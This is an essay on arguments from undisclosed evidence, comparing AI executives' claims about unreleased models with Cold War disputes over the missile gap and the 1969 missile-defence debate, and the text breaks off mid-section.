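# Appeals to undisclosed evidence in nuclear strategy and AI risk

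## What it means to argue from evidence that others cannot see

An appeal to undisclosed evidence is an argument whose decisive premise rests on evidence that the speaker says exists but does not show to the audience. In ordinary speech, it is some version of "if you knew what we know". Officials and weapons scientists argued this way through much of the Cold War about Soviet missiles, missile defences and test bans. More recently, AI researchers and executives have argued this way about how soon advanced AI will arrive and what their unreleased systems can do. Some of these claims were alarming and some were reassuring, but the audience always had to decide how much to believe on the speaker's word.

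In July 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, tried to tell the American public how the nuclear arms race stood. Officials had recently announced that the Soviet Union had set off three atomic explosions and was producing fissionable material in quantity. "I should like to present the evidence for this; I cannot," he wrote in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953). His rough guess was that the Soviet Union was about four years behind the United States and working at perhaps half the scale of the American effort four years earlier. He added that the known facts were consistent with this guess but did not prove it.

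Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, provides a milder case. In January 2026 he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields might be only one or two years away. Most of his evidence was public: a decade of steady improvement, and models that had gone from struggling with primary-school arithmetic to making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. But he also cited what he had seen inside the company, including "how even the next few months of models are shaping up", and his readers could not see those models. By his own account, the public trend supports an estimate of "a few years", so the shorter estimate depends more on the evidence from inside the company.

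### What is out of sight

When someone argues from undisclosed evidence, others cannot see the evidence, how it was selected, or the inference from it to the conclusion. Any one of these can be flawed even if the other two are sound.

First, the evidence may not exist, or it may be misleading. Oppenheimer warned his readers that the signs of Soviet progress might show only what the Soviet government wanted Americans to think. In this case, even an insider, meaning someone with access to the evidence, could not be sure what it showed.

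Selection is harder to notice, because every item the speaker mentions can be true. If a company runs twelve internal tests of a new model and its chief executive describes only the three most striking results, his listeners get a false picture even though he has told no lie. Amodei conceded a version of this point in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He noted that Anthropic's published reports on its models' abilities and risks already run to hundreds of pages, yet "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) singled out this statement as the important admission. Publishing more information helps outsiders only if the omitted information is similar to what is published.

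Oppenheimer gave a good example of how weakly an inference can depend on the evidence. He complained that a former President (evidently Harry Truman), whom officials had briefed on the Soviet programme, had publicly doubted all their conclusions. Oppenheimer blamed secrecy, which had made the subject so hard to discuss that people could not think about it properly. If he was right, as he may well have been, people can see the evidence and still misjudge it, which is a reason for caution about insiders' judgements generally. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history and handbook of American secrecy rules, gives an older example. In 1912 and 1913 the British navy chose a gun-control system for its warships in secret, and the secrecy was a major reason why it chose an inferior one. The navy could have made this mistake without anyone lying, and it suffered for it at the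 Battle of Jutland.

Knowing that a speaker is honest mostly helps outsiders judge whether the evidence exists. An honest speaker can still pass on a skewed sample or reason badly from a fair one. Outsiders often overlook these problems because they put all their effort into judging the speaker's honesty.

### The insider's rationale

In a chapter on the harm that classification does, Quist writes that officials find it too easy to claim special knowledge and then decline to share it with citizens, or even with most of Congress, for "alleged national-security reasons". Everyone else then has to accept the official's decision, on the grounds that "if others knew what the insider knows, they would agree with the insider's judgment".

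His illustration is a directive that President Reagan signed in 1984, which would have given the Defense Department control over certain unclassified information in civilian databases. In a reporter's account, the official said to be its principal author gave hostile foreign agencies as the reason for it: "I can't reveal the particulars of that threat, but it is expanding daily." The official named no agency, incident or quantity, and used the claim to support new powers over people who had no way to examine it.

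The rationale that Quist describes includes two claims, that the evidence exists and that anyone who saw it would reach the same conclusion. People can test the second claim without publishing anything, by asking others who have the same access. Truman's doubts would have counted against it in 1953. If several people who have seen the evidence disagree, a speaker who says "you would agree if you saw this" has made a false statement about those people, whether or not the threat is real.

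### Experts and leaks

Trusting experts does not always mean trusting undisclosed evidence. Most people rely on experts for most of what they believe about medicine or bridges, and could not follow the evidence if they saw it. This trust is reasonable because other experts can follow it. A patient who takes a drug on a doctor's advice relies on trials that rival doctors can read and try to repeat. Quist describes the same process in science, where peers review each small advance, and usually repeat the work, before they treat it as reliable.

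Classification shrinks that group of peers, sometimes to a handful of people, none of whom may have the right expertise, and it can leave only interested parties. Quist quotes a 1972 *Harvard Law Review* article on secret weapons projects, which said that the only people with any expertise on a complex new system often have a stake in it, so Congress may have no choice but to accept their assessment. For an outsider, deferring to such people is quite different from trusting a profession.

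The difference between open and secret research is a matter of degree. Quist also cites research on academic geneticists who withheld data behind their published papers, partly to protect their chances of publishing more, and people inside a secret programme may seriously debate the evidence among themselves. An outsider needs to know how many competent people, with how many different interests, can examine the evidence and object in public.

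Anonymous leaks raise a different problem from a known speaker's appeal to undisclosed evidence, because the audience sees some of the evidence but usually cannot see who supplied it. *Secrecy*, a historical appendix to the report of a US government commission on official secrets, describes a typical leak from October 1996. The *Washington Times* published details of a top-secret CIA report on Russia's control of its nuclear weapons, and CIA officials confirmed that the quotations were accurate. Reuters reported the next day that the disclosure helped critics of President Clinton who wanted a missile defence system. The appendix treats it as routine for people inside government to hand out classified papers to advance or damage a policy. The historian Alex Wellerstein made a similar point to Susan D'Agostino (2021) in an interview about his book on nuclear secrecy. He said that journalists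 mostly get secrets because somebody in government wants to kill a programme or hurt a rival, and that what they get is usually a very incomplete version of the internal discussion.

So leaks share the problem of selection, but they at least give outsiders something to examine, and a named speaker has a reputation that can suffer later. The journalist Barton Gellman, in The Century Foundation's *Secrecy, Security and Self-Government*, goes further and defends publishing some secrets outright, on the ground that government has no legitimate claim to sole control over what stays secret. When a reporter prints the document itself, readers no longer have to take the reporter's word for what it contains.

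### Why people withhold evidence

The oldest reason is to protect the source. A government that reveals what it knows may reveal how it found out, and so lose the spy or the broken code. The Venona project is the standard American example. From 1946, US Army codebreakers read messages between Soviet intelligence officers that identified spies inside the American government, but the public heard nothing of it until the 1980s. A joint history by two American intelligence agencies, which *Secrecy* quotes, calls the continued secrecy "not illogical" during the Korean War, since any advantage in codebreaking seemed too valuable to give up. But the Soviets had learned of the project early through a spy of their own, so for much of its duration the secrecy hid from Americans a project that Moscow already knew about.

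Another reason for secrecy is the information hazard, the risk created by spreading true information. The historian of science Peter Galison says in *What Have We Learned* that citizens need to know that binary chemical weapons exist and how dangerous they are, but do not need instructions for making them. Many people would draw the line in the same place. Secrecy of this kind has sometimes worked. During the Second World War, German scientists mismeasured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and so gave up on it as a material for controlling a reactor. American scientists had the correct figure and kept it out of the journals. Quist thinks the German programme would probably have gone much better if the Americans had published it.

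Companies also withhold evidence because it is worth money. A firm that publishes detailed results from an unreleased AI model tells its competitors what is now possible, and perhaps which methods are worth copying.

The argument for silence is unusually strong for software flaws, because until the maker of a program issues a fix, anyone who reads a description of the flaw may be able to use it. Wellerstein made the related point that a computer virus's code is already the finished weapon, while a state needs skilled people and an enormous industrial base before a nuclear design is any use.

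The speaker often cannot explain any of these reasons properly. An article in *Physics Today* on the control of atomic information observed that nobody could accurately define what was to remain secret without giving some of it away. Wellerstein gives the example of a censor who might say that a certain fact would show a North Korean scientist how to get a more powerful weapon from less fuel. A reasonable person would accept that explanation, but it would reveal much of the secret. Outsiders therefore get a refusal with no explanation, and they cannot tell from it whether the censor has an excellent reason or none.

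People who cannot see the evidence have grounds for suspicion. Those who describe a threat sometimes run the programmes whose budgets depend on it. Secrecy also confers status and keeps critics away. Wellerstein compares its rituals to those of fraternities and lodges, which make members feel special and lead outsiders to assume that everything inside must be well run. Quist believes that needless secrecy about radioactive fallout in the 1950s and 1960s did much to destroy public trust in the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of American nuclear weapons.

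AI executives face this suspicion too, on commercial grounds. Quartz remarked that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". When he called in September for the industry to slow down, Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible share offering. Amodei acknowledges that such warnings get his company accused of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. The suspicion is a fair reason to want better evidence, but a motive to exaggerate does not show that anyone has exaggerated.

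A decision to keep something secret can also have both good reasons and bad motives behind it. The National Security Archive, a private research group that works to get American documents released, says it does not want the government to disclose material that would spread nuclear weapons or harm an intelligence source, but it calls many of the government's refusals "dubious in the extreme". Some secrecy has very little motive. Wellerstein found that many papers remain classified because nobody has reviewed them yet, and that what censors black out is mostly dull, such as the size of a nozzle.

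Courts have done little to distinguish one kind from another. Since 1974 American judges have had explicit power to read withheld documents in private, but Quist reports that they seldom overrule the agencies. As of 1986 no federal appeals court had upheld, on the merits, a ruling that rejected an agency's claim of classification. A 1995 decision against the FBI was an exception, which Quist calls unique.

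### The outsider's dilemma

If listeners believe every claim of this kind, a speaker can bluff with little risk. The speaker benefits at once, and if the evidence stays secret, nobody may ever find out that it was weak. But listeners who ignore every such claim to avoid being bluffed will also miss true warnings, some of which may be important.

Venona shows the danger of either dismissing or believing every claim about secret evidence. Soviet espionage in Washington was real and the proof sat in government files, so people who dismissed all talk of spies were wrong. Truman kept denouncing the charges against the accused officials, apparently because nobody had briefed him on the decoded messages or because he had not grasped what they meant. Insiders at one level of secrecy can be outsiders at the next, and even the CIA did not learn of Venona until 1952. Meanwhile, Senator Joseph McCarthy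 and his allies accused federal employees of disloyalty on flimsy pretexts, and those who believed every accusation helped to ruin innocent people.

Many outsiders respond by saying nothing. Oppenheimer thought that no responsible person would offer an opinion if he believed somebody else knew the truth, and concluded that public opinion on nuclear weapons could not exist. Wellerstein has seen scholars defer in the same way, saying that too much about presidential control of nuclear weapons is secret for them to discuss it, although a lot of the information is public. Such deference, however modest it looks, leaves the decision to insiders and public evidence unused.

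Officials sometimes push their listeners towards belief by making doubt look disloyal. Charlie Savage of the *New York Times*, whom Outside the Beltway's *Secrecy and Democracy* quotes, described two government briefings on one day at which reporters asked for evidence. Both times the answer amounted to "just trust us", unless the reporters were more inclined to believe America's enemies. Nobody has to accept that choice. Testimony can raise the probability of a claim without settling it, and how far it should do so depends on details that differ a great deal from one case to another. Five questions bring those details out:

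1. What exactly did the speaker claim? "Three atomic explosions" can turn out to be false. A threat that is "expanding daily" probably cannot.
2. What did the speaker withhold, and why? The reason has to fit the thing withheld. Oppenheimer accepted that some atomic secrets should stay secret, but he denied that this covered the rough number of American weapons, which he believed the enemy already knew.
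3. What could outsiders check for themselves? Often it is more than they suppose. Oppenheimer thought that a careful analyst could extract "a fairly solid core of truth" from the public mass of rumour, fact and press releases.
4. Did others with the same access agree? Their agreement counts for more if they had nothing to gain from it, and disagreement among them undoes the claim that anyone who saw the evidence would be convinced.
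5. What later came out? This can take decades, as it did with Venona, and hindsight needs some care. A speaker can be right by luck or wrong on good grounds, so the later record has to include what the insiders actually had in front of them when they spoke.

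## The missile gap, 1957–1961

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Nobody could stop such a missile once it was in flight. Less than six weeks later the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind.

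For the next four years, politicians, generals and journalists cited secret intelligence to warn of a "missile gap", meaning a large and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs. President Eisenhower, who did not share their alarm, also had secret intelligence and would not release it either. American officials forecast that the Soviets would have between 140 and 200 missiles ready to launch by mid-1961, but at that date the Soviets had four launchers.

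### Rival secret numbers

In November 1957 a committee commissioned by Eisenhower finished a secret review of American defences, the Gaither Report. Somebody leaked it within weeks, and the *Washington Post* reported it on its front page. *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* gives the headline as "Secret report sees U.S. in grave peril". Readers learned how worried the committee was but could not read the report. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says that in one sense the report led to an overdue adjustment, but adds that Democrats hoping to win the presidency in 1960 had every political reason to play it up.

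The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop took up the charge in the summer of 1958 and accused the administration of misleading the country about the missile balance. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Secretary of the Air Force, was pressing it in private at about the same time. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, had briefed him in July. Symington then obtained much higher figures elsewhere and took them to Dulles, along with Thomas Lanphier, an Air Force reserve colonel and a top executive at Convair, which built the Atlas ICBM. Symington told the President that August, in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, that when Dulles asked where the figures came from, they replied, "From your own and other elements of the national intelligence system."

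Dulles had counted six Soviet ICBM launches. Symington's two sources put the number of long-range firings in 1957 and 1958 at about 80 and about 55. Yet Dulles also expected the Soviets to have ten operational ICBMs by 1959 and 500 two or three years after that. Symington saw that such a rapid buildup did not fit with only six tests, because the United States planned to test Atlas about 100 times by the time it had some 64 of them in service. He decided that the CIA must have missed most of the Soviet tests.

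Symington had found a real contradiction but drew the wrong conclusion from it, because he should have doubted the forecast of 500. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints a once-secret history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, who put the number of Soviet ICBM tests at ten by November 1958. If that count is right, the figure from Symington's secret sources was at least five times too high.

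According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, Eisenhower replied that Lanphier's information reportedly came from working-level intelligence officers. He said these officers heard bits and pieces of reports, many of them dubious, and never saw the evaluated intelligence. He thought American information on current Soviet strength was quite good, though people could reasonably differ about the future. He also recalled that two years earlier "certain people" had forecast a great fleet of Soviet bombers, and the Soviets had built only a small fraction of it.

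This was a good answer, and he was right about Lanphier's figures. But Symington could not tell whether the President had seen better evidence or merely preferred a smaller budget.

### The forecasts and the count

The government set out its formal view in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), classified judgements agreed by the intelligence agencies, with dissents in the footnotes. The 1957 and 1958 estimates both forecast that the Soviets would have ten operational ICBMs in 1959, as the President's son and aide John Eisenhower noted in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The central forecast of the dispute, NIE 11-8-59, followed in February 1960. It counted missiles on launchers, because missiles in storage posed little threat.

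The table below combines that forecast with the Army and Navy's separate view from later in 1960. The forecast is from Bird and Bird's reprint, and the Army and Navy view is from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September 1961 column comes from an estimate that drew on satellite photographs. The last column is the CIA's later count.

| Date | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | Joint estimate, September 1961 | Soviet launchers in fact |
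|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | a few | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 200 | 75–125 | 91 |

The CIA forecast that the Soviets would have 150 ICBMs in mid-1961, which was much closer to the Air Force's forecast of 200 than to the true number. Even the Army and Navy, who came nearest, were more than ten times too high. Yet writers often say that the CIA was right and the Air Force was wrong. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, writes that CIA analysts argued for no more than a dozen Soviet ICBMs while the Air Force claimed there could be hundreds. Dulles did give senators a similarly low figure in January 1960, when he said the Soviets had "a few, say ten".

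The agencies disagreed although they had much the same evidence, mostly a few dozen test flights and some rough guesses about factory capacity. NIE 11-8-59 assumed one plant producing missiles for the low end of its range and two for the high end. The disagreement about the years after 1961 was over Soviet intentions. Major General James Walsh, the Air Force's head of intelligence, believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority and would build until it had it. The other agencies expected it to settle for a force that could deter an attack or strike first in an emergency, and test flights could not show who was right. The agencies re-examined all the available evidence for the next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, later in 1960, but the services remained as far apart as before.

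The estimates were all too high partly because American analysts misread the tests of the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM. The missile was so cumbersome that it needed a massive installation to launch it, and in about 1958 the Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller one. The analysts did not know this, so when the tests continued, they reasonably took them for preparations to deploy the SS-6. They were also too ready to believe Soviet boasts. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. In June two of the CIA's leading missile analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, accepted this as fact in a paper on Soviet statements.

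Voters heard about the forecasts without learning that the agencies had privately admitted how little evidence they had. In an annex to the June 1961 estimate, the CIA (1961) conceded that indirect evidence played a much larger role in its missile figures than in its bomber figures, and that the trends were "at best only dimly seen".

### What the U-2 had photographed

Eisenhower's undisclosed evidence included photographs of Soviet territory taken by the U-2, a high-altitude CIA spy plane. On 5 August 1957, three weeks before the Soviet announcement, a U-2 following a railway line in Kazakhstan photographed the ICBM test site at Tyuratam in the distance. Another flew directly over the site two days after the announcement. U-2s also photographed Kapustin Yar, where the Soviets tested shorter-range missiles.

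The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union did not photograph most of the places where the Soviets might have been deploying ICBMs. Bird and Bird count only 24 flights in the whole programme, and Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, under pressure from Soviet protests and advisers who hoped for arms control. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts under Hyland (1959) told Dulles that high-altitude photography was the only reliable way to find the sites, and asked for more of it.

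The photographs could show that the Soviets had a real missile, but not how many they had deployed. Proving there was no large force meant photographing every place where one might be, and the Air Force could always say that the missiles were somewhere the planes had not flown.

Other evidence favoured Eisenhower. The same panel had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959. They had carried out 25, and the panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate", not a crash effort. Inlow and Proctor also asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles on a large scale. Inlow estimated from their answers that a Soviet force of the forecast size would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. That much activity should have left traces, and the analysts could not explain why they saw none. Eisenhower had fair grounds to doubt that the Soviet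 force was huge, but not to say how small it was, and his own intelligence agencies were still forecasting hundreds of missiles.

Secrecy about the U-2 kept this argument out of public debate, even though the Soviet government knew about the flights and was already complaining about them. As with Venona, the American public knew less about an American programme than Moscow did. The flights became public only after Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 near Sverdlovsk on 1 May 1960.

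### The 1960 campaign

In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, said that the Soviets could soon have three ICBMs for every American one. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the difference had narrowed, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. The new method was sensible, but the change came at a convenient time for the administration. Time's *Of War & Warning* reported that Symington, by then a presidential hopeful, charged that "the intelligence books have been juggled". He claimed that the gap was still more than three to one, according to the press account *Soviet Power Data Juggled to Balance Budget Symington Says*.

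Dulles defended the new figures at a closed Senate hearing on 29 January. When he said that the CIA did not know how many Soviet missiles had failed before launch, Symington asked whether he did not know or did not want to say. Dulles replied first that his sources on failures were highly sensitive, and then that the CIA did not get enough information about failures on the ground. Even a senator with access to secret testimony had trouble telling whether the CIA lacked the information or was withholding it.

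Gates had told the public that the gap was narrowing, but according to Symington, Dulles had told senators that the Soviets would have more missiles ready to launch than the previous year's estimate had allowed. In a speech that March, *Let's Clear Up the Confusion About National Defense Now*, Symington (1960) therefore asked the administration to publish the expected ratio of Soviet to American ICBMs as a partial remedy. He said this would give away no classified information. He had already threatened to release percentages himself if officials disputed his account.

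The request was reasonable, and granting it would have stopped officials from telling the public one thing and senators another, but the ratio would still have rested on the same bad forecast. Symington also relied on General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force. Power had calculated that 150 Soviet ICBMs and 150 shorter-range missiles could destroy 95 per cent of America's retaliatory forces if no bombers were in the air. Checking his arithmetic required no clearance, but it was doubtful whether the Soviets had, or would soon have, the 150 ICBMs.

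John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his presidential campaign, and the Arms Control Association says he "consistently mischaracterized" the trend. Day rejects the common story that officials withheld the facts from Kennedy until he took office. But a full briefing in 1960 would not necessarily have corrected him, because he could have found a gap in the official estimates too. The official forecast for mid-1961 was at least 140 Soviet missiles, while American plans, as Symington had described them two years earlier, called for about 65 Atlas missiles that year, plus some of other types.

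### Corona and the estimate of September 1961

In August 1960, on its fourteenth attempt, the CIA's Corona programme first succeeded in photographing the Soviet Union from orbit. That mission produced more usable pictures of the country than all the U-2 flights together, but the photographs were coarse and the coverage took months to build up. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working ICBMs.

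The agencies were slow to lower their estimate of the Soviet ICBM force. In June 1961 they still put it at 50 to 100, according to John D. Gresham of the Warfare History Network. By September they had identified three ICBM complexes under construction and found nothing at many suspected sites. They then lowered the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, "a sharp downward revision", in NIE 11-8/1-61, which the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even so, the agencies claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places they had not suspected.

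Better evidence improved the forecasts as well as the count. In September 1961 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and they had 91 by then. The fear of Soviet missiles also had some basis. The same estimate gave the Soviet Union 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. The June estimate had given almost the same number, but on weaker evidence.

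The Air Force dissented again, estimating the Soviet force at about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and about 250 by mid-1963. One of its reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". But Khrushchev would have behaved the same way if he were bluffing, so his behaviour could not show that he had the missiles.

### Gilpatric's speech

Officials in the new administration had begun to back away from the gap months earlier. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's Deputy Secretary of Defense, told WGBH that he and the Secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off". McNamara said as much at an informal meeting with reporters, which embarrassed the White House. Gilpatric was speaking long afterwards, and the conclusion he recalled came before the agencies had revised their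 estimates, so he may have been thinking of the whole balance of forces, including bombers, in which the United States was plainly ahead. Murrow (1961), the director of the government's overseas information service, described the balance that way in the first half of 1961, calling the missile gap "a matter of limited significance".

On 21 October, a month after the new estimate, Gilpatric made its conclusion public in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. He listed some American forces, including 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles. In the text printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. He gave no number for Soviet ICBMs and did not mention the satellites. He came closest to naming his evidence when he said that the Iron Curtain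 was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Soviet boasts on trust, a remark quoted in Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*.

Gilpatric's speech was another appeal to undisclosed evidence, and an ordinary listener could check it no more easily than Symington's claims. It also served a policy, as Symington's had. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he explained that the administration wanted to warn the Soviets off during the Berlin crisis and win its allies over to a new NATO strategy. Kennedy read the text in advance, and the Secretary of State changed parts of it. Gilpatric was right because he had far better evidence than anyone had in 1958, but ordinary listeners could not tell this from the speech. The Soviet government could check his claim because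 it knew how many missiles it had.

### Budget interest and honest caution

The services' estimates of the Soviet ICBM force matched their budget interests. The Air Force, which ran the American ICBM programme, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Bird and Bird say that the estimates reflected both the services' convictions and their knowledge that these forecasts would affect their share of defence spending.

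Gilpatric, a former civilian official of the Air Force, remembered how hard the service fought for Minuteman, its next ICBM. It first wanted several thousand missiles, then 2,000, and was very unhappy with the final decision to buy 1,000. When the Secretary of Labor visited missile sites to settle some strikes, Air Force officers persuaded him to take their case directly to Kennedy, bypassing McNamara. An outsider would have been right to discount the Air Force's figures in 1960, though none of this proves that its analysts shaded them.

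Bias cannot explain the whole error. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its forecast for mid-1961 was nearly 40 times too high. The Army and Navy had a motive to give low numbers, and they also overshot. Budget interest probably explains why the Air Force was at the top of the range and the other services at the bottom, but all of them overestimated because the evidence was poor and they habitually assumed the worst. Defence planners can reasonably do this, because preparing for too few missiles may be much worse than preparing for too many. But an estimate of what the Soviets could build is misleading when it reaches the public as a prediction, as happened with McElroy's three-to-one figure.

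The strategist Wohlstetter (1974), who had been prominent in the 1969 dispute over missile defence, argued that American analysts later underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy, and did so for much longer than the missile gap's three years or so. If he was right, the analysts were not simply biased towards exaggeration, and a critic who concluded in 1961 that official figures were always too high would have been wrong for most of the following decade.

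### What a clearance did not show

Insiders also went wrong because they hid evidence from each other. Early in 1960 the Air Force briefed the heads of the intelligence agencies from a long list of suspected Soviet launch sites, but it had not given the data to the expert committee responsible for assessing such evidence. The committee's chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, had to formally demand a written version. The list had looked like strong evidence until the experts examined it. Of about 95 possible sites, they could confirm only Tyuratam, which everyone already knew about. They rated four others as possible and twelve as undetermined, and marked the rest doubtful or negative.

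Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, described the same problem from his time as an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls that he and his colleagues held Top Secret clearances, took the missile gap for granted, and spent years working out how to survive a Soviet surprise attack. By his account, his colleagues found the new figures hard to believe when he told them in late 1961. Their clearances had let them see the Air Force's view of the evidence, but the September 1961 estimate, which drew on satellite photographs, carried a codeword that required a further clearance beyond Top Secret.

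Ellsberg also says that he helped draft Gilpatric's speech. In *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961*, an excerpt from the memoir, he accepts some blame for "greasing the skids" towards the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Gilpatric's account of the drafting names several people but not Ellsberg.

Ellsberg's best-known remarks on secrecy come from an earlier memoir, *Secrets* (2002). He recalls warning Henry Kissinger, late in 1968, about the clearances above Top Secret that Kissinger would receive as President Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg told him he would first feel exhilarated, then foolish for having written about these subjects for years without knowing this information existed. Within weeks he would start to think of everyone without the clearances as fools. It would take him a few years to learn how often the secret material was wrong or incomplete. By then he would be almost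 unable to learn from experts who lacked the clearances, because he would keep wondering what they would say if they had seen the same papers.

Ellsberg's memory is the only source for the conversation, and he wrote this version more than thirty years later, after a long public campaign against official secrecy. His description of how people behave is plausible, and it explains the insider's confidence without reference to lying or budgets. But insiders are sometimes right to dismiss outsiders. Eisenhower rejected Lanphier's figures because Lanphier had not seen all the evidence, and Eisenhower was right. Dismissing an outsider does harm when the outsider has noticed something true, as Symington had when he saw that six tests were inconsistent with 500 missiles.

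The government tightened access further after the gap had closed. The agencies' 1963 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (State Department), carried a covering note that barred recipients from copying it, or from revealing its existence without authorisation. An analyst with an ordinary clearance would not have known to ask for it.

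## The 1969 dispute over missile defence and Soviet first-strike plans

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union built the large missile force that American intelligence had wrongly forecast for 1961. By early 1969 it had more than 200 SS-9s, very large ICBMs that could carry one enormous warhead or several smaller ones. The United States kept about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, and American officials began to ask whether the SS-9s could one day destroy nearly all of them in a surprise attack.

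On 14 March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptor missiles for shooting down incoming warheads. The full plan had twelve sites. The Johnson administration had proposed much the same equipment, under the name Sentinel, mainly to protect cities. Nixon made protecting Minuteman missiles its main purpose, so the case for building it now depended on showing that those missiles were in danger.

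The argument that followed was unusually open. Robert Machol, who later became president of the Operations Research Society of America, wrote in *The ORSA Guidelines Report* (1982) that it was the first time the public had heard the technical arguments about such a decision in full. But some of the important numbers and most of the evidence about Soviet intentions were secret.

### Laird and the SS-9

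Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, told senators in March that the Soviets were going for a first-strike capability and that there was no question about it. A country with such a capability could destroy so much of its enemy's nuclear force in a surprise attack that the enemy could not retaliate effectively. Laird's main evidence was the SS-9, a missile so large that it seemed unnecessary for destroying cities. He inferred that the Soviets had built it to destroy Minuteman silos.

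In May, his director of research, John Foster, said that possibly "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 American ICBMs would survive a Soviet attack in 1975, according to The Press in *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969). He assumed that the Soviets would by then have 500 SS-9s with three warheads each. Intelligence analysts had judged only that the Soviets could build that many, so his figure had the same weakness as McElroy's three-to-one ratio in 1959.

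The intelligence agencies did not share Laird's certainty about Soviet aims. In June, *Soviet Nuclear Intentions* (1969), by Peter Grose of the *New York Times*, described a secret estimate that they had just agreed on. According to Grose, they thought the Soviets were strengthening their forces faster than expected and probably wanted more than equality with the United States. But the agencies ruled out, for the foreseeable future, both a Soviet first-strike capability and a specific intention to achieve one. No agency dissented, not even the Pentagon's own intelligence agency or those of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

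Grose did not name his sources, who may well have wanted to damage Safeguard. Still, his report gave outsiders a specific reason to doubt Laird. Laird had said there was no question about Soviet aims, but the agencies evidently disagreed. Grose also reported that some intelligence officials privately resented the Pentagon's selective use of raw data.

A CIA memorandum written two days after Grose's story shows how hard it was to tell which of Laird's claims came from intelligence. In the memorandum, *"White Paper" Statement by Secretary of Defense* (1969), Bruce Clarke, who ran the agency's strategic research office, described the statement on Safeguard that Laird had given to a House subcommittee in May as a mixture of formal estimates, current intelligence reports, and judgements apparently made in the Defense Department. He could trace only one figure to material that the CIA alone had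 given Laird directly. The CIA had warned that the Soviets could have as many as 2,500 ICBMs by the mid-1970s if they kept building at the rate of 1967 and 1968.

Laird had asked the CIA to project Soviet forces on the assumption that the current rate continued, and the agency had attached explicit caveats to its answer. He did not misquote the CIA, since he kept the "if" and the "could". But readers of his statement could not tell that the figure of 2,500 rested on an assumption he had requested, or that the CIA was not predicting it.

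Estimators had been arguing about Soviet aims for years. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* records that analysts in the 1960s generally thought the Soviets were seeking supremacy in strategic forces. The CIA's Board of National Estimates doubted that the Soviets could realistically hope for decisive superiority. These views are compatible, since a government can want something it has little chance of getting, and Laird's phrase "going for" did not distinguish between the aim and the chance of achieving it.

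### The paragraph that Helms removed

The agencies also disagreed over whether the SS-9 could aim its warheads separately, as an American MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) could. The Soviets had begun testing the missile with three warheads in 1968. With separate aiming, one SS-9 might destroy three silos, whereas three warheads that fell close together could threaten only one silo or a small area. The CIA did not believe that the tests showed separate aiming, but Defense Department analysts argued that the warheads landed in a pattern resembling the layout of a Minuteman field.

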